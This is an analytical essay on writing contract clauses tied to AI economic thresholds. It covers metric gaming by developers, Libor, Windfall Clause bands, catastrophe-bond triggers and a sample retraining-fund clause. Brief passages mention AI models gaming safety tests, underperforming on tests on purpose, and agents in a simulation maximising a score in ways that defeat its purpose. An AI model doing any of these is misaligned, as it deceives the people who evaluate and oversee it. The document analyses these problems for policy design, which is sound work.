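Catalini and colleagues expect the problem to grow as AI agents take on more work, because agents can satisfy a measurable stand-in for what people want without doing what they want. Safety testing has the same difficulty. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report results on tests of whether models pursue the right goals, but that it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game those tests.

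Some AI benchmarks have lost value in this way. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI wrote more than a thousand new problems to match GSM8K, a popular test of school arithmetic. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models' scores barely dropped, so a lower score on new tasks can distinguish between developers.

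Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, is a more deliberate case. On LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous chatbot answers, Meta entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, which ranked second. The version it released to the public ranked around 32nd. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before the release.

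Repeated attempts raise the highest score even if no version is better than another. Suppose 27 equally good systems take a test with a margin of error of five points either way. The highest score will be about five points above the systems' true level through luck alone. A tester can prevent this by registering every attempt in advance and averaging the results, as long as the developer can't run the test itself.

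A developer can also game a threshold if it sees the questions in advance. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems, but Epoch AI, which built the test, disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a high score. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and there is no evidence that it did. But a partner with $10 billion a year at stake would want more than a verbal agreement. The best protection is a fresh random sample of tasks, written after the developer has finished the system and kept secret until the test.

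### Libor

Libor, the London Interbank Offered Rate, is the best-known case of people manipulating a figure that contracts depended on. It was supposed to be the interest rate at which large banks could borrow from one another, and it set the payments on loans and other contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Every working day, a panel of banks estimated their borrowing costs. For years the dollar panel had 16 banks, and the published rate was the average of the middle eight estimates.

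Traders at several banks asked the colleagues who submitted the estimates to raise or lower them slightly to benefit the traders' own positions. During the financial crisis, some banks also submitted low estimates to avoid looking weak. British and American authorities fined Barclays about £290 million in 2012 and later fined several other banks.

Ignoring the highest and lowest estimates limited the damage but didn't prevent it. Suppose the 16 estimates run from 3.00% to 3.15% in steps of 0.01, so the average of the middle eight is 3.075%. If the bank at 3.11% submits 2.90% instead, its estimate no longer counts, but the 3.03% estimate moves into the middle eight and the average falls to 3.065%. On a position of $100 billion, that difference is worth $2.5 million over three months.

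A panel of AI raters has the same weakness, even if the clause uses their median. Regulators eventually moved markets to rates calculated from actual transactions. SOFR, the main replacement for dollar Libor, is based on overnight loans backed by US government bonds. It is much harder to manipulate, but it measures something slightly different, so old contracts needed an adjustment. Tests of finished work would likewise be more trustworthy than ratings but cover less of the economy.

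### Prices and profits

If a clause requires AI to be cheaper than workers, the developer can meet it by selling below cost. Suppose a credit report costs a bank $400 when an analyst writes it and costs the developer $500 when AI does. If the developer charged $300, it would lose $200 on each report, or $20 million on 100,000 reports. That is less than one day's revenue share in the earlier example. A developer that wanted to delay meeting the threshold could charge $450 for a report that cost it $5.

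The safeguard is to use the audited cost of running the system instead of its price. This works fairly well, but the auditor has to decide how much of the development cost to include in each report, and a friendly supplier could provide computing power below the market rate.

A developer can delay reaching a profit threshold by shifting profit to another company with the same owner. A developer that makes $30 billion in profit a year will reach a total of $100 billion in a little over three years. If it pays the other company $12 billion a year for patents, its own profit falls to $18 billion a year and it needs more than five and a half years. Counting the profit of the whole group, excluding payments between its members, largely solves this. It works less well for independent partners, since a developer could overpay its cloud supplier in return for a favour elsewhere. No accounting rule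 would stop a developer from delaying profit by spending more on research, which it might have done anyway.

### Release dates and redactions

A developer can also delay the verdict by delaying a release, if the clause covers only systems that customers can buy. The parties can prevent this by counting a system from the day the developer's own staff start using it. METR used such dates at Anthropic, and according to Brinsa, one of the most useful was the day a model became available to most employees. A developer could avoid that date by giving the system only to a small team, so a clause should count any use beyond testing.

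Enforcing such a rule requires access to the systems themselves, because a system may perform below its real ability on a test if someone benefits from a low score. Brinsa notes that METR neither requested nor received access to try Anthropic's unreleased models.

The developer usually holds the best evidence and may have good reasons to keep it secret. METR's agreement with Anthropic allowed the company to redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that it had done so and to tell readers whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. These measures prevent a company from hiding the fact that it made redactions. However, according to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

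AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks for a time limit on redactions and a short list of permitted reasons, such as security and customers' privacy. A time limit suits AI research, where secrets go out of date quickly, but it is less useful for a payment that falls due this year. The parties to a contract can also agree to show the unredacted evidence only to the other side's outside lawyers and experts, an arrangement courts use in patent cases.

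### Changing the promise

Even if the parties can't manipulate the measure, they can still change the promise. OpenAI and Microsoft revised their AGI clause twice and then dropped it, and nobody else had a right to object. Such changes are usually fair between two companies, since both have to agree. They are a problem when the promise is meant to help others, such as workers who would use a retraining fund. A clause can require the consent of a trustee who represents those workers and delay any change by, say, two years. These protections work if a court can enforce them, but they do little for a voluntary policy that a company can rewrite whenever it likes.

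A party can also escape a commitment by ending a contract linked to it. GeekWire found that Amazon's commitment to invest a further $35 billion in OpenAI would have ended if a separate collaboration agreement between the companies ended. That agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how easily either company could have terminated it.

A company can also deliver less than it promised without formally changing the promise. On 12 September 2026 Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the pledge, which OpenAI's announcement didn't mention.

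*Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes an Illinois scheme, passed in July, that audits AI companies against their own promises. Such audits make broken promises easier to detect, but they also give companies a reason to promise less.

### Expert panels

The usual proposal is to have a panel of independent experts apply these safeguards, so that the developer doesn't judge its own case. If the clause is vague, though, people will argue over who sits on the panel instead. In the three-group economy, AI can do most of the work measured by wages but not by hours. Suppose the clause says only "most work" and three of the five panel members measure work by wages. The panel will find that the threshold is met by one vote, and replacing one of those three members could reverse the verdict.

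Cotra raises a related concern about plans for outsiders to "verify" or "audit" AI safety. No settled methods exist yet for measuring the risk that people lose control of AI, and companies rarely make claims precise enough for anyone to confirm or refute, so evaluators have to rely on judgment that others can't inspect. An economic threshold is easier to specify, but a panel without an agreed method would have much the same problem.

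In commercial arbitration, each side often names one member, and those two choose the chair. The chair has the deciding vote, so conflict-of-interest rules matter most for the chair. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has written a standard, AEF-1, that includes a question about whether anyone working on an evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that this question misses people who have just left a company or are about to join one. During METR's assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with the company, yet the answer on the form was "No". By comparison, the journal PNAS asks its authors about interests over the previous 48 months.

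Assessors' ties to competitors matter too. Bak-Coleman points out that in 2025 Anthropic invested in Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors. The public announcements don't show whether the investment gives Anthropic any control over Goodfire.

A strict rule would exclude many people who understand the subject. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Irwin quotes, calls the AI universe "a very small one". As a compromise, American heart specialists let a panel member with ties to a company that makes a competing product discuss their treatment guidelines but not vote on the affected recommendations. A panel on an economic threshold can also draw on more people than one on AI safety, because much of its work involves sampling, pay data and the quality of professional work. A retired government statistician, for example, might make a better chair than an AI researcher.

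Paying the panel's members is easier to arrange than appointing them. The Forum's letter rules out any payment that depends on the findings. Each side could pay half of a fixed fee into an account before the panel meets, so that its members earn the same whatever they decide.

But evaluators can depend on the industry less directly. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, discloses in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. These were unrestricted donations, and Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations. Still, the donors' wealth depends partly on how well their employers do. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the Forum's members have extensive ties to the industry through their donors and staff.

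An evaluator may also go easy on a company in the hope of being invited back. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies that have given it access to their models and free use of them. This range makes METR less dependent on any one company, but not less dependent on the industry as a whole. The parties to a contract could appoint evaluators for a single term and bar them from working for either side for some years afterwards.

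The panel also needs access to the evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes giving a METR team "employee-like access", but according to Brinsa, Anthropic could still decline individual requests during METR's assessment. A contract can go further by letting the panel order its own tests. It can also let the panel assume that any evidence a party withholds would have hurt that party's case, as courts sometimes do. A developer might still withhold evidence to protect a valuable secret, even if doing so weakens its case.

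The standard of proof can matter as much as the level of the threshold. Suppose the panel estimates the task share at 52%, with a margin of error of five points. There is roughly a 78% chance that the true share is above half. That is enough if the standard is "more likely than not", but if the panel has to be 95% sure, it would need an estimate of about 54%. If the share were rising by four points a year, the stricter standard would delay the verdict by about a year. Testing four times as many tasks would halve the margin of error and shorten the delay to about six months.

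The losing side might appeal even a hopeless case if the old payments continued during the appeal. To remove this incentive, the parties can hold the disputed money in an account until the appeal ends. They can also limit appeals to conflicts of interest, errors in arithmetic and failures to follow the written method.

A finding that AI has not met the threshold can't be final, because AI keeps improving. But letting the developer request a new test every few months brings back the problem of repeated attempts. With the same margin of error, a system with a true share of 48% has about a 22% chance of scoring above half on any one test, and about a 62% chance of doing so at least once in four tests. Requiring two passes in a row would reduce the chance of wrongly passing to about 5% for any pair of tests.

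## Matching the measure to the commitment and writing the clause

A panel that estimates the task share at 52% can't be certain that AI does most of the work. Whether it should wait for better evidence depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A retraining fund that opens a year early wastes some money, but a security upgrade that comes a year late could let someone steal a dangerous model.

### The cost of being wrong

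A commitment can take effect before AI has reached the threshold (a false alarm), or fail to take effect after AI has reached it (a miss). Let p be the probability that AI has reached the threshold, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and waiting has an expected cost of pM. Acting is therefore cheaper when (1 − p)F < pM, which rearranges to

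p > F / (F + M)

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Act when p is above | Measured task share at which to act |
|---|---|---|
| A third as much | 75% | 52% |
| The same | 50% | 50% |
| Four times as much | 20% | 48% |
| Twenty times as much | 5% | 46% |

The last column is for a threshold of one half and a test with a margin of error of five points either way. If disagreement between raters widened the margin to 20 points, the 46% would fall to 33%.

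Nobody knows F and M exactly, but a rough ratio is often enough. If a miss is 10 times worse than a false alarm, the rule gives 9%, and if it is 30 times worse, 3%. Both are far below "more likely than not". The bigger difficulty is that a false alarm usually hurts the developer, while a miss hurts workers or the public. The parties should therefore agree on the ratio before signing and write the resulting number into the clause.

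These ratios are only illustrations, but they show why different commitments need different measures:

| Commitment | Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Profit sharing | About the same | Audited profit |
| Support for workers | Perhaps four times as much | Tests of AI on the workers' tasks, plus employment |
| Licence rights | About the same | A fixed date, or tests on an agreed sample |
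| Safety measures | Perhaps twenty times as much | Evidence from inside the developer |

### Profit sharing and the Windfall Clause

A promise to share profits can wait until a company reports them, because there is nothing to share before the company earns them. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits. The amount would depend on a company's profits as a share of gross world product, the combined output of all countries. The dollar figures below assume world output of $120 trillion a year, roughly its current level.

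| Annual profit as a share of world output | In dollars | Share of profit in this band that the company donates |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

In one example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes $488 billion, a little under a tenth of that profit.

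This design limits the damage from mistakes. A dispute over $1 billion of profit changes the payment by $10 million in the second band and $200 million in the third. Under the old AGI clause, Microsoft could have lost its whole licence in a dispute. The small payments in the second band also let everyone check that the arrangement works before large sums depend on it. Because the bands grow with the world economy, inflation alone can't trigger a payment.

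High profits don't prove that AI caused them. Saudi Aramco made about $161 billion in 2022, enough to put it in the second band, because oil was expensive. O'Keefe told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, that a windfall begins at 1% of world output, a level no company has come near. A profit threshold is more likely to miss transformative AI than to be met without it, since competition could keep AI prices too low for any developer to make a windfall.

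A company has most reason to sign while it doubts that it will have to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues calculate that a company with a 1% chance of the profits in their example would take on an expected cost of about $650 million in present value, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models a race between developers and finds that companies gain from joining in a wide range of cases and rarely want to withdraw after learning how capable their rivals are. Real companies may be more likely to withdraw than those in the model once the sums become large.

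### Support for workers

Misses are more serious here, since a worker who gets help two years late may already have lost a home or left the profession. False alarms are also less wasteful, because most people would benefit from some retraining.

Several proposals would have support start automatically. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Warns AI Could Hit Jobs, Taxes, and Society All at Once*, the ideas in OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) include safety nets that expand when disruption from AI crosses pre-set thresholds. Each proposal needs different data:

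| Proposal | What would trigger action | What someone has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Disruption from AI | Lost jobs, hiring or pay, and how much of the loss AI caused |
| Liu | Changes in the use of robots and their effects on work | Where firms use robots, for which tasks, and what happens to hours and pay |
| Kandasamy | Levels that endanger economic stability | Hours of work automated, income redistributed, and the share of people employed |
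| Nayebi | AI productive enough to fund a public income | AI's productivity and running costs, and the public's share of the profits |

*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) explains why job counts are not enough. If robots take over moving goods around a warehouse, the workers may keep their jobs but pick and pack for fewer hours. Liu therefore wants firms to report which tasks machines take over. Liu also suggests timing how long governments take to notice a change, respond with more than an announcement, such as a funded scheme, and get support to the people affected.

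*The Human Utility Factor* (Kandasamy, 2026) reviewed 32 AI governance frameworks and found no enforceable numerical limit on harm to the wider economy. The paper proposes a score that multiplies measures of people's agency, wellbeing and economic stability. In a simulation, AI agents trained to raise the score did so with a lot of automation and little redistribution, which defeats the score's purpose. Kandasamy concludes that redistribution needs a separate minimum. A contract that combined several measures into one score would have the same weakness.

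Who qualifies for support matters as much as the trigger. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* criticises OpenAI's idea of help for "industry-specific displacement" because it resembles the restrictive rules of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a former US programme for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* instead recommends ordinary unemployment insurance, which already exists in every state and responds to many kinds of shock. But claims for that insurance would be a poor trigger, because they did not rise with unemployment in 2026, according to Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*.

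It seems best to decide separately when a developer starts paying into a fund and whom the fund helps. A measure of AI's abilities can determine when payments start, and the fund can then help anyone in the listed occupations who loses work, regardless of whether AI caused the loss.

### Paying for a public income

Nayebi (2026), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, asks how productive AI would have to be for its profits to fund a large public income. The benchmark is $12,000 a year for every American adult, or about 11% of GDP. In simplified form, the threshold is

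γ\* = [b / (kΘ(1 − c))]^σ

- γ\* is the productivity AI needs on tasks that machines can do, relative to automation before AI.
- b is the size of the public income as a share of GDP.
- Θ is the share of AI profits that the public receives, through taxes or ownership.
- c is the share of AI income that goes on running costs and compliance, which Nayebi sets at 60%.
- k reflects how much work machines can do and how much capital the economy has.
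- σ, set at 0.66, measures how easily the economy can replace one kind of task with another.

If the public receives 14.5% of the profits, roughly the effective US corporate tax rate, AI has to be about 5.6 times as productive as earlier automation. If the public receives a third of the profits, the requirement falls to 3.2 times. Even at the current tax rate, a smaller public income of 5% of GDP would require AI to be only 3.3 times as productive.

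Nayebi recommends tracking γ by measuring productivity on a fixed set of tasks in each sector and combining the sectors with fixed weights, much like a task share with base-year weights. Θ is harder to measure because tax authorities would have to separate a company's AI income from its other income and find profits moved abroad.

Nayebi says the threshold is not a rule for deciding policy, and it would make an awkward trigger because a government could meet it by raising taxes, with no change in AI, or put it out of reach by cutting them. But the threshold does show why a finance ministry can't tell from a task share whether it can afford a public income.

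### Licence rights

When a licence depends on AI's abilities, a wrong verdict mostly moves money between two companies. In the earlier example, a one-year difference in the date moved $10 billion between Microsoft and OpenAI. A verdict that comes too early is not clearly worse than one that comes too late, so "more likely than not" is a fair standard, and the parties gain most from a condition that is cheap to judge.

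A fixed date is the cheapest option, but it exposes both companies to the risk that AI will advance much faster or slower than they expected when they signed. If they want to share that risk, they can test AI on an agreed sample of work and set a latest date on which the licence ends whatever the test results.

### Safety measures and the promise to assist

A task share is a poor measure for safety, because a system could be dangerous while doing only a small part of the economy's work. Thresholds for AI research and tests of specific dangerous abilities track that risk more directly.

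The rule also suggests introducing precautions in stages. Suppose a miss would cost $20 billion. If unnecessary extra security costs $1 billion, the developer should add it once the probability of danger passes about 5%. If an unnecessary pause costs $20 billion, the developer should wait until the probability passes 50%. With a single threshold for both, the developer would add the security too late or pause too early.

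In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that nears AGI first, and to assist it instead. It leaves the details to separate agreements, but says a typical trigger would be a probability, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

Under the error-cost rule, even odds make sense as a threshold if wrongly leaving the race is as bad as wrongly staying in it. The Charter expresses concern about a race "without time for adequate safety precautions", which suggests that wrongly staying in could be much worse and that the threshold should be lower. But leaving is hard to undo, and it would be a serious mistake if the rival turned out to be careless. OpenAI may have had good reasons for choosing even odds, but the Charter doesn't give any.

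The meaning of "success" is also unclear. If it means building AGI at all, several rivals could have a better-than-even chance at once, and OpenAI would have to choose which to assist. If it means building AGI first, three equally matched developers would each have at most a one-in-three chance. The promise would then never take effect in a close race, which is when it would be most useful.

OpenAI seems to have moved away from the promise. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, expects only "periods where we need to collaborate" with governments and "other AGI efforts" before proceeding further. Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in August 2026, so it hadn't clearly withdrawn the promise.

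Competition law is another obstacle. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a case in which four consumers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of agreeing to slow AI down. The accusation rests largely on the companies' public statements. Evidence of an agreement would be easier to find if a developer had promised in writing to stop competing with a named rival. A developer that wanted to make such a promise would be wise to get the government's approval first.

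### Basis risk and catastrophe bonds

The measure in any commitment may not match the event the parties care about. Insurers have long dealt with this problem, which they call basis risk. Investors who buy a catastrophe bond lose some or all of their money if a disaster meets the bond's trigger conditions, and the money goes to the insurer or government that arranged the cover. Artemis' *Basis Risk* explains the trade-off between two kinds of trigger. A trigger based on actual losses matches the harm closely but is slow to pay. One based on a physical measurement pays quickly, but it may pay for a strong storm that does no damage or fail to pay for a weak one that causes severe floods.

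Jamaica's bond pays only if the air pressure at a storm's centre falls low enough. In 2024 Hurricane Beryl narrowly missed the required pressure, so Jamaica got nothing, although its prime minister had declared the island a disaster area (Insurance Journal, 2025). In October 2025 Hurricane Melissa met the condition, and nine days after landfall an independent firm confirmed that Jamaica would receive the full $150 million.

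The World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) describes the replacement, which divides the island and the sea around it into 19 boxes, each with its own pressure threshold. It pays between 30% and 100% of $200 million, depending on how low the pressure falls. The sliding scale reduces the cost of small errors, but the bond still pays nothing for a storm that just misses the threshold.

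Reuters compares the AGI clause with catastrophe bonds and favours triggers based on measurements such as wind speed over those based on total insurance losses or a government's declaration of an emergency. Such measurements would prevent many disputes, but they can also fail to trigger a payment when the damage is real. Jamaica's bond depended on air pressure and did not pay out after Hurricane Beryl, although a trigger based on the prime minister's declaration would have. In an AI clause, a test score is like air pressure, and employment is like the actual losses.

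Besides its bond, Jamaica has emergency credit and other insurance, so it doesn't rely on one trigger. In Artemis's account of Hurricane Beryl, a disaster-finance specialist says the credit and other insurance gave the country access to enough money without the bond. A clause can similarly take effect if either of two different measures reaches its threshold.

Modellers used records of past hurricanes to estimate a 3.86% chance per year that the new bond would pay something. Nobody has comparable records of AI reaching economic thresholds, so pricing the same kind of cover for AI would be mostly guesswork.

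### The pandemic bonds

The World Bank's pandemic bonds show what happens when a trigger demands too much certainty. The bank sold them in 2017 to help the world's poorest countries respond to outbreaks. World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus payment, including:

- at least 250 cases and 250 deaths
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries
- laboratory confirmation of more than 20% of cases
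- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began
- exponential growth in the number of cases

The brochure promised payment "within days of an outbreak", according to the Center for Global Development. But the independent firm that checked the payment conditions did not report that Covid-19 had met them all until 17 April 2020, more than a month after the World Health Organization called it a pandemic. The bonds and related insurance paid $195.84 million to 64 countries, and the last of the money arrived by the end of September.

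In *The future of pandemic financing*, Meenan blames much of the delay on the growth condition, one of seven he counts. He says that a slightly different pattern of new cases might have prevented any payment, and advises starting with simple triggers. If a real pandemic had a 90% chance of meeting each of seven independent conditions in time, it would meet all seven only 48% of the time. An AI threshold that requires a system to be autonomous, better, cheaper and reliable on most work also combines several conditions, so it could go unmet for the same reason.

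Clarke (2020), in *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back*, describes a choice between paying early, which sometimes means overreacting, and waiting until a pandemic is certain. The designers chose to wait. Clarke cites evidence that responding a month sooner to the West African Ebola outbreak could have prevented more than half of Sierra Leone's cases. Because delay can do that much harm, the error-cost rule would have favoured paying much earlier.

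The bonds also paid nothing for the Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 and 2019, a failure that *The devil's in the detail* criticises. A committee released $61.4 million for them from a separate discretionary fund. A written formula protects investors from arbitrary decisions, but a committee with money and authority can sometimes act faster.

### A sample clause

Suppose a developer promised on 1 May 2025 to help office workers retrain, and an independent trustee signed on the workers' behalf. Their clause might read as follows.

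1. Promise: The developer will pay $200 million a year for five years into a retraining fund for US office workers. Payments start 90 days after the panel finds that either the ability condition or the employment condition holds.
2. Ability condition: A single AI system can do at least half of the computer-based work that people in the United States did in 2024, the base year.
3. Task list: Annex A contains every task in O\*NET release 29.2 that people can do entirely at a computer, including rare ones. Nobody may add or remove tasks except under the review rules.
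4. Weights: Each task counts by the hours people spent on it in the base year. Annex B gives the hours, based on government employment figures and a survey of how workers divide their time.
5. Tests: Every December the panel draws 400 tasks at random, giving tasks with more hours a higher chance. People who do the job write a complete assignment for each one, with the files and messages a new employee would have. A professional whom employers rate as average does the same assignment without AI. The AI system gets no more help or checking than the professional.
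6. Passing: AI passes an assignment if most of nine blind comparisons rate its work at least as good as the professional's, and if its audited running cost is no higher than the professional's pay for the work at 2024 rates.
7. Systems: The panel tests leading systems that are on sale on 30 November, and any that the developer's own staff use for more than testing. The best single system determines the result.
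8. Margin of error: The ability condition holds if that system passes at least 192 of the 400 assignments, or 48%. This number already allows for a margin of error of five points, and neither side may ask for a further allowance.
9. Employment condition: Employment in the occupations in Annex A, averaged over 12 months, falls at least 15% below its 2024 level for any reason. The panel uses the government's monthly household survey as first published.
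10. Judge: The developer and the trustee each name one panel member, and those two choose the chair. The panel announces its decision by 31 March. Either side may appeal only over a conflict of interest, an arithmetic error or a failure to follow this clause.
11. Review date: On 1 May 2028, and every three years after that, the panel reports whether the task list still resembles office work. Changes need the trustee's consent and take effect two years later.
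12. Fallback date: If neither condition has held by 31 December 2032, the developer pays half the total anyway and the promise ends.

The 48% comes from treating a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm. The employment condition covers the case where AI does badly on the tests but firms cut jobs anyway. Both sides accept that it would also take effect in a deep recession. The fallback payment gives the developer less to gain from delay.

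### What the clause would have returned

Nobody has run this test, so existing scores can only suggest the result. GDPval covers mostly documents and spreadsheets. Its best score was 47.6% at launch in autumn 2025, and the highest so far in 2026 is GPT-5.5's 84.9%. The Remote Labor Index covers more complex projects, and its best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026. Neither test covers meetings or work that depends on knowing the firm. The table gives AI no credit for that work and combines the best score on each test.

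| Make-up of computer-based work | 2025 estimate | 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Half documents, half complex projects | 25% | 63% |
| 40% documents, 40% complex projects, 20% untested | 20% | 50% |
| A third of each | 17% | 42% |

The answer for 2025 is clearly no, even allowing for the better models released late that year. The employment condition wouldn't have held in either year. In the ADP payroll data, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 4% higher in June 2026 than in November 2022, although it fell among young workers.

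The 2026 estimates are too close to the threshold to say whether the ability condition is met. The developer would point out that they combine GPT-5.5's score on documents with Claude Fable 5.2's score on projects, while the clause requires a single system. GPT-5.5 passed only 6.3% of the projects, so its average in the first row would be 46%, just below the required 48%. The developer could also cite Epoch AI's finding that none of six recent models met its standard for an employee.

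The trustee would reply that GPT-5.5 is no longer among the strongest models, and that Fable 5.2 might do well enough on documents to pass by itself. GDPval also compared AI with professionals who had 14 years' experience on average, a higher standard than the clause's average worker. Giving AI no credit for untested work is probably too harsh, because AI can already answer emails and search a firm's records.

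Both sides have reasonable arguments, so the panel would have to run the test. At GDPval's average costs, the professionals' work and the comparisons for one system would cost about $450,000, which is little compared with a promise worth $1 billion. The test would settle how many of the 400 assignments AI passed, but the parties could still argue about whether the assignments included enough of a firm's background information or whether the professionals were average.
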